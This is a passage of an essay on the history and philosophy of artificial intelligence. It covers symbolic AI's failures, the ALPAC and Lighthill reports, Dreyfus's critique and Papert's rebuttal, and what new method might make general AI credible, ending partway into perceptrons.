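# What kind of new method would make artificial general intelligence credible, given AI's past failures

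## What failed before, and what the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system able to do almost any cognitive task as well as a human. Researchers have proposed ways to build one since the 1950s. For the first three decades, most of them worked within symbolic AI, an approach in which programmers write down facts and rules and the program reasons by manipulating symbols. Symbolic AI produced theorem provers, chess programs and many useful programming techniques, but no general intelligence. Most work now rests on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data so that the program learns its behaviour from examples. The most familiar results are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and usually go through further training.

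The pioneers of symbolic AI were able people with working programs, and many of them expected AGI. Their failure to achieve it is a reason to doubt that these newer methods, or methods nobody has tried yet, will produce it. How much doubt it justifies depends on what exactly failed, and the record is mixed.

In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three co-authors proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". According to *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the proposal rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The proposers granted that the computers of the day, which had at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory, might be too small and slow for this. But they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to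 write programs that made full use of those computers.

### How a symbolic program worked

At the 1956 workshop, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that constructed proofs in mathematical logic. The General Problem Solver (GPS) followed about a year later. With GPS they tried to separate problem-solving technique from knowledge of any one subject. The program used means-ends analysis, in which it compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, applied an operation that reduced it, and repeated the process.

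In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) illustrated the technique with school algebra. With numbers in place of their letters, the problem might be 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. The goal is an expression of the form "X = some number". The program finds an unwanted 2X on the right and subtracts it from both sides, which gives 3X + 3 = 12. It then subtracts the unwanted 3 on the left from both sides to get 3X = 9. Dividing by 3 removes the last difference and gives X = 3, without any guessing or wrong steps.

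The procedure's competence came from a programmer, who supplied the rule that one may subtract the same quantity from both sides, the list of differences worth noticing, and the pairing of each difference with an operation that removes it. Someone has to write all of that again to use the procedure on a problem in medicine. Newell and Simon acknowledged that how a system might set up such a "problem space" for itself was still a research question.

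They nevertheless drew a very general conclusion from twenty years of such programs. They defined a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols (physical patterns of any kind) that combine into larger expressions, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates a thing if the system can use the expression to affect the thing or to behave in a way that depends on it. If an expression designates a process, the system can also carry out that process. General-purpose computers come close to fitting this description. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, on the scale seen in human action. "Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that someone could organise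 a large enough symbol system to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon called the hypothesis an empirical generalization, not a theorem. But because the sufficiency half says only that a symbol system "could" be organised to be intelligent, it is hard to see which failed program would count against it, since a different organisation might always have worked. The early programs tested a narrower claim, which Newell and Simon called the heuristic search hypothesis. It says that symbol systems solve problems by generating and modifying candidate solutions until one passes a test, using rules of thumb (heuristics) to decide what to try next. People who say that symbolic AI failed usually mean that heuristic search with hand-written knowledge did not lead to general intelligence. That is a serious criticism, but it does not refute the broader hypothesis.

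### What went wrong inside the programs

The algebra problem was unusually easy to search, because each step led to only one sensible next step. In most problems, every step opens several. If each situation has B continuations, a search D steps deep has to examine B^D lines, a growth known as the combinatorial explosion. A chess position allows about 35 legal moves on average, so looking ten half-moves ahead, five by each player, means examining about 2.8 × 10^15 lines. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of the field, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could analyse 200 million moves a second in 1997. At that rate, a complete search to depth ten would take over five months for a single move. A computer a thousand times faster could search just under two half-moves deeper in the same time.

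Real chess programs skip most of these lines, and human grandmasters skip nearly all of them, seldom considering more than a hundred branches. But Newell and Simon were clear that such selectivity normally slows the explosion rather than prevents it.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969, is less intuitive. Suppose a robot's program describes a room in logical sentences, one of which states that moving the red block to the shelf puts the red block on the shelf. That sentence doesn't imply that the blue block is where it was, that the door is still shut, or even that the red block is still red. The programmer has to add sentences about everything the action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that could change, this may take 100,000 sentences, nearly all of them stating that an action left a fact unchanged. Philosophers and AI researchers also use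 the term for the broader problem of finding what is relevant to a situation without checking everything one knows. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a reply to a British critic of the field, McCarthy treated this as a task for any problem solver, human or machine, which has to isolate the relevant information from all its previous experience.

Then somebody has to put the knowledge in. Newell and Simon reported an estimate that master-level chess requires roughly 50,000 stored patterns, each linked to suitable moves. If an expert and a programmer could agree on one pattern every fifteen minutes (an invented but fairly generous figure), they would need about six working years, and the program's knowledge would still be limited to chess. This problem is the knowledge bottleneck. Its usual symptom is brittleness, where a program performs well inside the area its rules cover and absurdly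 just outside it, without any indication that it has left that area. Douglas Lenat, who spent much of his career on the problem, liked the example of a skin disease program that diagnoses measles when given the details of a rusty old car.

The remaining flaw is that the symbols were not linked to the world. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), a review of machine translation for the US government, printed samples of a Russian article on space biology as translated by programs of the day. In one, the cells of different tissues became "cages of different fabrics", and in another, guinea pigs became "maritime piglets". Russian uses one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric, and the program had only the words to go on. Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, cited the psychologist John Macnamara's view that infants learn language the other way round, first working out what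 a speaker means and then connecting the words with that meaning.

A better dictionary might have prevented the cages, but the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that the trouble goes deeper than missing knowledge. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook that pairs Chinese phrases with suitable Chinese replies. People outside believe they are having a conversation, but the person inside has no idea what it is about, and a thicker rulebook would not change that. This is a somewhat odd explanation of past failures, because Searle assumes the room's replies are perfectly good. A more modest version of the complaint explains more. A program without senses cannot check its symbols against anything or learn a new fact by looking. Early researchers knew this and put off dealing with it. Brooks describes how, after a 1963 thesis showed that a computer could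 recover the edges of carefully lit wooden blocks, others felt entitled to type in descriptions of blocks and work on reasoning alone.

These difficulties made each other worse, which is part of why they were so hard to solve. Heuristics limit the combinatorial explosion, but each heuristic is knowledge that someone must enter. The more knowledge a program has, the more it must search to find what is relevant.

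### The reports and the winters

ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, worked for the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had funded machine translation research for about a decade. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, meaning useful output without a human editor, and that there was no immediate prospect of any. In one test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editors could repair the output, but when the Georgetown University project tried this after eight years of work, the result cost more than an ordinary translation and took slightly longer. There was also no shortage of human translators.

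Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation. Hutchins (1996) credits the ALPAC committee with ending substantial US funding for about twenty years, but thinks people exaggerate how suddenly this happened. The University of Texas continued its work until 1975, and several projects, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding before the committee reported. He also puts US agencies' spending on American research closer to $12–13 million than to the $20 million that ALPAC gave and others have repeated.

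In Britain, the blow to AI came from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field whom the Science Research Council had asked to assess it. He spent two months reading and asking questions, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill gave some credit to practical automation and to computer models of the nervous system, but he was scathing about general-purpose programs, a goal that seemed "as remote as ever". He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. He found that programs succeeded when their programmers had built in a large quantity of human knowledge about one narrow domain. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings.

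Lighthill's critics had reasonable objections. In the same volume, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland objected that Lighthill had failed to recognise that basic research into the mechanisms of intelligence has its own aims. McCarthy pointed out that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. He also thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty behind hand-entered knowledge, which was that nobody knew a general way to represent facts about the world in a program, and most researchers expected to need progress on that before machines could acquire knowledge by themselves. These objections had little effect on funders. British academic confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey Programme.

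By then a boom was under way. Developers of expert systems built businesses on Lighthill's observation by choosing a narrow domain, interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one such system, XCON, to configure customers' computer orders, and other companies followed. The boom ended in the late 1980s. Large rule sets proved expensive to keep up to date and unreliable on cases at the limits of their domains. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and fast enough. The US Defense Department's research agency cut its spending on AI soon afterwards. Japan's national Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, ended a decade later well short of its goals.

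Historians call these periods of withdrawn money and interest AI winters, and usually count one in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s. The winters are poor evidence about AI methods. ALPAC based its advice partly on how cheaply the government could hire human translators, and competition from workstation makers ruined the specialised-hardware business without disproving any theory of intelligence.

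### Missed dates, stalled methods and proofs

People who cite this history as a record of failure run together at least three things.

The most common kind of failure is a missed date. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. McCarthy bet £250 on a similar prediction with a 1978 deadline, and lost. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. It relied on brute-force search. Newell and Simon had written in 1975 that nothing in theory ruled out good chess by this method, but that experience had made it look much less promising. A missed date is evidence about the forecaster's judgement and should lower trust in their next date, but it is weak evidence about the method.

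A method that stops improving is a more serious problem. Showing this takes a series of results over time that barely improve despite continued effort and money. ALPAC tried to provide something like this by comparing translations from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM with output from 1964, and noted that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins objects that this was hardly a fair comparison, and he seems right, because the 1954 program handled a small set of sentences it had been built for, while the later ones, some still experimental, had to translate unprepared scientific prose. The comparison shows that early success on chosen material is little evidence of ability at the general task, but it does not show that translation programs had got worse or even stood still. Georgetown's eight years without a usable unedited translation are better evidence of a stall.

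Even when a method really has stalled, a different method may still succeed at the same task. Lighthill thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and he was probably right about the techniques he had looked at. But by the end of the century, banks and post offices routinely used machines to read handwriting, many of them with neural networks that had learned from examples.

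A proof of impossibility is different. Newell and Simon give the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. The remaining 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 tiles that are each the size of two adjacent squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, while every tile covers one of each. No amount of cleverness or computing power will change this result. But the proof depends on its premises, and if a single tile can be cut in half, the board is easy to cover.

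Neither report contains anything like this about machine intelligence, or claims to. ALPAC said that nobody could rule out sudden success in machine translation, but thought it very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that the output was useless without editing but was still convinced that fully automatic translation would come some day. Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the year 2000. The reports that froze the funding contain no argument that symbolic AI faced a barrier in principle. Others did argue this, above all the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and their arguments need a separate examination.

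### What would count as a new method

If progress stalls because of the method, the natural response is to change the method, but every new program looks to its author like a new method. A methodological change here means a change in how a system gets its competence, rather than a better program of the same kind. Such a change can occur in several places.

One is the representation, the form in which a program states its problem. The chessboard puzzle shows how much this can matter. Someone who thinks of the board as 62 squares faces a hopeless search through arrangements, but can finish in a minute after seeing it as 32 squares of one colour and 30 of another. Newell and Simon raised the worry that this may only move the search from possible coverings to possible ways of seeing the problem. They described the question of how a program might find the colouring argument by itself as largely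 unexplored.

Another is the source of knowledge. Lighthill observed that the chess programs of his day owed their modest success to a formula for scoring positions that drew on human players' experience, and that the computer mainly contributed speed. A program that derived its formula from records of games, or from playing against itself, would get its competence from a different source, even if it searched in the same way. Such a change directly addresses the knowledge bottleneck, although data also has gaps.

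A source is of little use without a learning procedure, the rule by which the system changes in response to what it receives. Lighthill reported that programs could learn to recognise words from successive speakers only when the vocabulary was about as small as the ten digits. Researchers could get as much recorded speech as they wanted, but they lacked a procedure that could make use of more of it.

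The last element is usable scale. Scale becomes a change of method when a system can turn additional computing power or data into competence it could not have had before. More computing power does not do this by itself. As the chess calculation shows, a thousandfold increase lets a full search look barely two half-moves further ahead. Scale can also expose a weakness. John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, asked for large projects in computational linguistics because work with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

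In practice these changes arrive together, so it is hard to tell which one caused an improvement. In 2018 Brooks described deep learning networks as having the same structure as those of thirty years earlier, but with more layers. Researchers had needed far more computing power, a modification to the individual units and a way of training the network in stages to make the extra layers learn. Scale and learning procedure therefore changed at the same time, and someone who credits the wrong one will misjudge what to expect from the next system.

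McCarthy complained that every so often somebody in AI thinks of a general scheme that will handle any problem, provided the machine has the specific knowledge a human has about it. One of his examples was GPS, and he noted that belief in it had led to mistaken published predictions. He still thought it likely that one of these schemes would eventually prove adequate. But nobody in 1957 could have told from the latest scheme's generality or first successes whether it would be the adequate one. The question is therefore which change in representation, source of knowledge, learning procedure or usable scale should raise confidence in AGI, and what evidence would show that the change had really occurred.

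## The view that a new method must remove a barrier of principle

In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI had failed because of what its programmers assumed about knowledge, and that better programs built on the same assumptions offered no more hope. He had held a version of this view since the 1960s. According to Brey's essay *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students at MIT told Dreyfus that the AI laboratory there was making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. Soon afterwards RAND, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, hired him to assess Newell and Simon's programs. His report concluded that they had solved certain kinds of problem without learning anything about intelligence itself, and RAND released it in 1965 over their objections.

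Dreyfus conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, so his barrier of principle is weaker than the proof about tiles on a chessboard. He thought that the programs depended on assumptions nobody had good reason to believe, and that no amount of further work could make up for a false assumption.

### The four assumptions

The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer at some level, usually with neurons as on/off switches. Dreyfus thought that evidence from neurophysiology already counted against this, because a neuron's firing rate seems to carry information and varies continuously. He added that even if the assumption were true, it would do little to support the kind of program that Newell and Simon wrote, because a brain could consist of digital parts connected at random and follow no such program.

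The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules, whether or not people notice themselves doing so. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express everything people understand, even if people do not use those rules themselves. An astronomer's equations, for example, correctly describe a planet's orbit, though the planet does not solve equations to stay in it. In the same way, rules might reproduce what a person does even though the person does it by some other means.

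The ontological assumption, which concerns the world rather than the mind, is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour breaks down into separate facts, each the same fact in every situation. Formal rules need such facts to work on.

Different programs need different assumptions. Newell and Simon offered the General Problem Solver as a theory of human thinking, so they needed the psychological assumption as well as the epistemological and ontological ones. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, wanted to build intelligent machines "without any prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid", as quoted in The New York Review of Books's review of Dreyfus. Such a program does not need the psychological assumption, and Brey points out that the epistemological assumption would be enough to guarantee its success. The ontological assumption holds for chess because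 the rules fix what a bishop is wherever it stands. Brey thinks this is why symbolic AI did best at games, mathematics and logic. No program strictly needs the biological assumption, which mainly made researchers more optimistic.

The obvious reply from physics is that the brain obeys physical laws, a computer can solve the equations that express them, and so a computer can in principle reproduce whatever a brain does. Dreyfus accepted nearly all of this, but objected that such a computer would be processing information about the chemistry of neurons, whereas AI researchers were trying to process facts about the world. He also suspected that the simulation might be physically impossible, citing H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. Bremermann's limit rules out enormous exhaustive searches, but it applies to brains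 too, so it does not show that a computer could never keep up with a 1.5-kilogram brain. Dreyfus's case against rules is therefore barely a case against digital computers as such.

### Why rules could not supply relevance

His main argument grew out of machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had imagined a short story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers take the pen to be a playpen, because toy boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, since people know, in a sense, infinitely many such facts. In response, Minsky proposed giving the program some common-sense physics.

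Dreyfus thought that Bar-Hillel had claimed too much, because a machine can derive infinitely many facts from a smaller number without storing them all. But he also thought that both men had missed a harder problem. If somebody whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may well be a fountain pen, because the situation changes what the usual sizes of boxes and pens signify. A programmer can add a rule for spy films, but then needs one rule for recognising a spy film and another for scenes in which the pen is a child's playpen after all, and every such rule has exceptions of its own.

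Minsky later proposed frames, which are stored descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, and the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus replied in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that the program would then need a frame for recognising which situation it was in, and so on without end. He used betting on a horse race as an example of a situation that no list of relevant facts could cover. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, past performance, jockey and competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced bettor who learns such a fact can see that it matters.

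Each added fact slows a symbolic program's search for what is relevant, but people usually find it easier to recall what is relevant the more they know about a subject. Dreyfus inferred that people store and retrieve knowledge in some quite different way.

Dreyfus called this other way skill, or know-how, and took his account of it from his brother. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can identify, such as the number of pieces on each side. With experience, the player starts to notice features of the whole position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and then to judge positions by what matters for a goal. A grandmaster usually sees the right move at once, and may check it afterwards. Dreyfus denied that the expert must still be following the beginner's rules unconsciously. He compared this to supposing that anyone who learned to cycle with training wheels must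 now be using invisible ones.

Critics objected that he had described how expertise feels, which need not reveal what produces it. They had a point, because the feeling of simply seeing a move is weak evidence about what happens in a grandmaster's brain. The regress of rules is a better argument because it does not depend on introspection. It shows that something other than another rule has to settle which rules apply. But people settle this with finite brains, and the argument does not show that only a living body could.

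### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel also gave Dreyfus an explanation of why researchers had not noticed the barrier. In a talk to AI researchers, Bar-Hillel complained that people who got a computer to do something for the first time tended to think that only technical work remained. He thought that going from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little was a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well.

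Dreyfus considered this too generous, because it treats the mistake as a misjudgment of distance. Calling even an easy result a first step requires a reason to think that more steps of that kind would eventually reach the goal. He found no such reason in the programs that Minsky collected in 1968. One of them, by Thomas Evans, solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests about as well as an average tenth grader. Evans sketched a more general version, but Dreyfus found no further publication about it. Another, by Ross Quillian, stored the meanings of words in a network and contained only 50 to 60 definitions. Nobody had reported how fast the network would grow as Quillian added words, which was the important question. Minsky thought that great intelligence would take about a million facts, and he admitted that the programs in his book would bog down as their files grew, but he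 still described them as steps towards handling knowledge.

Dreyfus kept finding the fallacy for another forty years. In 2007 he applied it to Cog, an abandoned MIT project to build a humanoid robot after some success with insect-like ones. He repeated his brother's joke that, by this reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon. In 2012 he traced the same pattern from the optimism of the 1960s to the people then awaiting a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to transform human life, and again argued that early progress gives no assurance of reaching the final goal.

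Early success sometimes does lead to the goal, which the joke about the monkey leaves out. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute, and within sixteen years further steps of broadly the same kind had taken aeroplanes across the Atlantic. Nobody could have told the Wrights' case from the monkey's by measuring how high each had climbed. Early success predicts final success only if the remaining steps are of the same kind, and judging that requires knowing how the method works.

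If a method fails at some kind of task because it needs an assumption that is false there, any other method that needs the same assumption will fail at that task too. Early successes on easier tasks should therefore not raise anyone's confidence in the other method. On this view, a new method should raise confidence only if it does not need the assumption that made the old one fail. A larger set of rules or a faster search counts for very little by this standard, but a program that becomes competent without anyone writing down the facts is at least a candidate.

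A method that removes a barrier of principle is only a candidate for achieving general intelligence, because another obstacle may still stop it. The criterion also depends on correctly diagnosing why earlier methods failed. If early programs had failed mainly because their computers were too small, removing a philosophical assumption would not have helped.

### What Dreyfus asked of newer methods

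By 1992 neural networks were a candidate for such a method. They were attracting researchers away from symbolic AI, and Dreyfus was delighted. The designer of a network gives it examples of inputs with the right outputs, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of its connections until its outputs match. Nobody has to state a theory of the subject. The network might still find such a theory for itself, so Dreyfus suggested training several networks from different starting points and checking whether they all arrive at the same higher-level features. Researchers had looked for such features in NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, and had found none that were consistent. He took this as evidence that a system can acquire a skill without a theory. Networks therefore seemed to avoid the assumptions that had made symbolic AI fail.

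Dreyfus thought that neural networks would probably fail because of how they generalise. He told a story in which the army tried to train a network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well, even on photographs it had not seen, but it failed completely on a new set the researchers took later. All the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus gives no source for this story, and it may be a legend, but the problem is real. "Tank" and "sunny" fitted the training pictures equally well, and nothing in the pictures showed which of them the army cared about. A designer can restrict what the network can learn, but then some of the intelligence comes from the designer.

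A person also has to choose the examples and the right answers. If the world changes, as it did for anyone forecasting oil prices in 1973, the network cannot detect that its training no longer applies. Dreyfus therefore saw more promise in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards or penalties that follow. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, without an expert telling it which moves were correct.

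Dreyfus said that such a program would still have to respond sensibly to situations unlike those it had trained on, approach each situation from a perspective, as people do, and actively look for what matters in it. Keeping statistics on which features matter would not be enough, because features often matter only in combination. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and the relevant ones may differ from one situation to the next. Somebody also has to define the reward. In games the rules define it, but most human affairs have no simple objective measure of success, and people rely on their needs and emotions to judge how things are going.

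He therefore saw two options for AI researchers. They could write down everything people understand through being human, which he thought hopeless, or build a learning machine similar enough to people to generalise as they do. He thought the second option at least as unlikely to succeed.

Fifteen years later Dreyfus applied the same standard to researchers who had taken his side. Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher on whom Dreyfus drew most, held that people normally deal with things by using them, without first forming a description of them. Some researchers tried to build this into programs. Philip Agre and David Chapman's Pengi played a computer game by reacting directly to whatever filled a role, such as a block of ice close enough to kick, and kept no model of the whole scene. Dreyfus admired the idea but objected that the programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant,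 and that Pengi learned nothing. He agreed with the philosopher Michael Wheeler that the simplest test of any approach to AI is whether it can solve the frame problem, which Pengi, like the MIT robots, only avoided.

Dreyfus's favourite approach was Walter Freeman's model of the rabbit brain. Freeman held that when a rabbit learns that a smell means food, the activity of its whole olfactory bulb acquires a new stable pattern, and all the older patterns shift slightly to make room. The activity then tends towards the new pattern whenever a similar smell arrives. Past experience thus changes how the animal perceives the next situation, without its brain having to store a description of the food or search a list. Dreyfus believed that this might dissolve the frame problem. But he also held that for things to matter to a machine as they matter to people, its programmers would have to include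 a cultural background and a model of a body much like ours, with human desires, pains and ways of moving. He thought such a project had no chance of success.

### Machines that learn without a body

Large language models have since provided a test of two claims that Dreyfus did not always distinguish. The first is that programs working from hand-written facts and rules will not achieve common sense. The second is that no digital computer will, unless it has something like a human body and human concerns.

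The claim about rules has held up well. The systems of 2025 and 2026 that handle ordinary language did not acquire that ability from a programmer's list of facts about boxes and pens. A language model does follow rules in the sense that it runs on a digital computer that multiplies numbers exactly as instructed, but those rules are about numbers. Dreyfus distinguished simulating a device from processing facts about the world, and by that distinction they are no more rules for interpreting "pen" than the equations of chemistry are. Language models also lack the symptom he pointed to, because the amount of calculation per word in a trained network of a given size does not depend on how many facts were in its training text. Storing more facts may take a larger network, but the model does not search through them one by one.

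The broader claim has fared much worse. Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that a programmed machine faced with a new usage must either apply a rule or take "a blind stab". His example was "The idea is in the pen", said in a conversation about promising authors. Current language models interpret such remarks without difficulty, and usually still interpret them correctly when the setting changes, for example from a nursery to a spy film. Success on the famous sentences proves little, because the models' training text includes discussions of them, but the models also handle newly invented ones. Brey expected computers without bodies to be limited to well-defined formal domains, but these models can handle everyday conversation, which is not such a domain.

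In a television programme that set Dreyfus's views against those of Douglas Lenat, Dreyfus's opponents cited Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, a body that others moved around in the world, and long practice in dealing with people, any of which might have been necessary. This reply is fair about Madeleine, but it does not work for a language model trained only on text, which has none of these things and can still usually predict what will happen to a glass knocked off a table.

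Dreyfus's defenders can answer that people with bodies wrote the text, and that their sense of what matters shaped every sentence of it. Current training methods give this answer some support. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a program can check, which makes these tasks similar to backgammon. For conversation, they often rely on people's ratings of the replies, so the sense of what is appropriate still comes from humans. This is close to what Dreyfus said about networks in 1992, but it changes his conclusion considerably. If a machine can acquire the results of human embodiment from what people have written, it does not need a body of its own, at least for whatever the writing covers.

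The defenders are then likely to invoke the first-step fallacy and say that success with text and code is not evidence of progress toward general intelligence. They may be right. But the charge has content only if they can say which remaining step is different in kind before somebody takes it. Dreyfus's writings suggest that this step is responding to what is relevant in situations where the written record gives little help and nobody has defined success in advance.

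Suppose an AI system ran a small business for a year while conditions changed in ways that its developers had not anticipated and its training data did not cover. The business's owner might stop caring about growth after an illness, or a supplier might become unreliable for reasons mentioned only in a casual remark. A competent human manager would notice most of these changes. If the system noticed them about as often, without anyone retraining it or pointing out what mattered, and if similar systems did as well in many unrelated jobs, the claim that a sense of relevance requires a humanlike body would be false. Dreyfus's view would gain support if the systems repeatedly failed in one particular way, such as confidently continuing with a plan that no longer had a purpose, especially if more training reduced their other errors but not that one.

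After such a success, a defender could still say, perhaps correctly, that nothing really matters to the machine. But that is a claim about what the machine experiences, and whether a system is an AGI depends only on what it can do.

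## The view that untried methods have not yet failed

A failed program shows that one way of doing a task does not work, not that no computer can do it. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused Dreyfus of confusing the two. Seymour Papert was a mathematician who led AI research at MIT with Minsky, and his memo is furious. He thought Dreyfus's conclusions were the same as those of his maiden aunt Agatha, who at least gave her honest reasons for them. But the memo also contains a good early statement of the case for methods that nobody has properly tried.

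### What a failed program shows

Papert found three separate claims in Dreyfus's papers: that there is a limit in principle to what digital computers can do, that AI research had stagnated, and that programs could not go far beyond what they had already achieved.

He granted that limits exist, but thought they had no bearing on research. Nobody can program a computer to draw a round square, but people cannot draw one either. Even if a limit applied only to computers, researchers would not know what to stop working on unless somebody could say where the limit was.

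Dreyfus did try to say where the boundary was, using chess as one of his main examples. He had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. While one of his later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new MIT program by Richard Greenblatt, which beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had only described existing programs and had made no prediction. Papert thought Dreyfus faced a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance, then the supposedly nearby boundary could lie beyond the ability of most human players. If it was, then Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, and readers had little reason to trust his method of finding it. The same argument works against anyone who treats the best current program as a guide to the limits of later ones.

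Papert thought Dreyfus's most serious error was taking the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem was unsolvable. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that computers would take too long to search large stores of facts. He seemed to imagine a machine that reads a telephone directory from the first page until it reaches the right name. With a million names, this takes half a million comparisons on average. But if the names are in alphabetical order, the same computer can open the directory in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, which finds any name in about twenty comparisons.

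Papert gave a similar answer to Dreyfus's worry about context. Dreyfus had written that every word contributes to the meaning of its context, so a program would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since x depends on y and y depends on x. Adding the two gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Mutual dependence is therefore no obstacle in itself. But this doesn't solve Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box and pen, because nobody knew how to write the equations for that case.

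Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the failures had shown that the tasks were beyond the machines of the 1950s, one could still ask what a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity might do. The question is fair, but the answer depends on the method. Extra speed barely helps an exhaustive chess search but helps some other methods a great deal.

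### How to recognise stagnation

In response to the claim that AI had stagnated, Papert asked how anyone was measuring progress, and how much of it would refute the claim. Dreyfus had mocked an MIT robot that took minutes to pick up a block. Papert explained that most of the delay came from the robot's electronic eye, which the researchers had chosen because it was easy to write programs for. They had since cut the time to a tenth, but he thought this improvement was as meaningless as the original delay. The researchers cared about how long their algorithms took to analyse an image once it was in the computer, which was a matter of milliseconds.

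He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes. Their successors worked on metals or equations and often could not have built an aeroplane. An outsider who expects each AI researcher to produce a whole intelligent machine will mistake a maturing field's specialisation for stagnation.

That may be true, but it makes stagnation very hard to detect, because a stagnant field also produces specialised problems and people who are good at solving them. Papert asserted that there was steady progress and named MIT programs that solved algebra word problems and separated drawings of blocks into objects, but he gave no test that could have shown he was wrong. Twenty years later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus reported in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that researchers had hoped to enlarge such limited domains, called "microworlds", and join them together until they covered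 the real world, but had found no way to do it. So although Dreyfus was wrong about chess, he judged symbolic AI's overall prospects better than Papert did.

The memo more usefully lists four barriers that can keep a project from succeeding. A Turing barrier (after the mathematician Alan Turing) means that no finite machine can do the task. A theory barrier is a gap in what researchers currently know. An economic barrier means that nobody will pay for the memory or the years of programming that an idea requires, and a people barrier means that too few capable people are working on it. Only a Turing barrier is permanent, so anyone who argues from a past failure to a future one has to say which barrier caused the past failure, and this is seldom clear from the failure alone.

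### The perceptron

The best evidence for this view comes from a method that Papert helped to discredit. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built and simulated simple neural networks called perceptrons. A perceptron had a grid of sensors, a layer of units that each responded to some part of the grid in a fixed way, and an output unit. The output unit multiplied each incoming signal by an adjustable weight, added up the results, and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. A trainer showed the machine patterns with the right answers, and whenever it made a mistake, a simple rule adjusted the weights of the active units.

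Rosenblatt thought that intelligent behaviour would be too hard to specify in advance, so he proposed to specify the machine instead and let it develop the behaviour. This changed both the source of knowledge and the learning procedure. He oversold the method as badly as Simon oversold symbolic programs. He announced the first machine "capable of having original ideas" (quoted in Dreyfus and Dreyfus), but it could only sort simple patterns.

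In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert proved that such machines had definite limits. A small example shows the kind of difficulty. Suppose an output unit receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and should switch on only when exactly one of them is 1. The unit multiplies the signals by weights a and b, and switches on when the sum exceeds a threshold t. It must stay off when both signals are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either signal alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least as large as t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both signals are 1. No choice of weights and threshold works for all four inputs, so training cannot find one.

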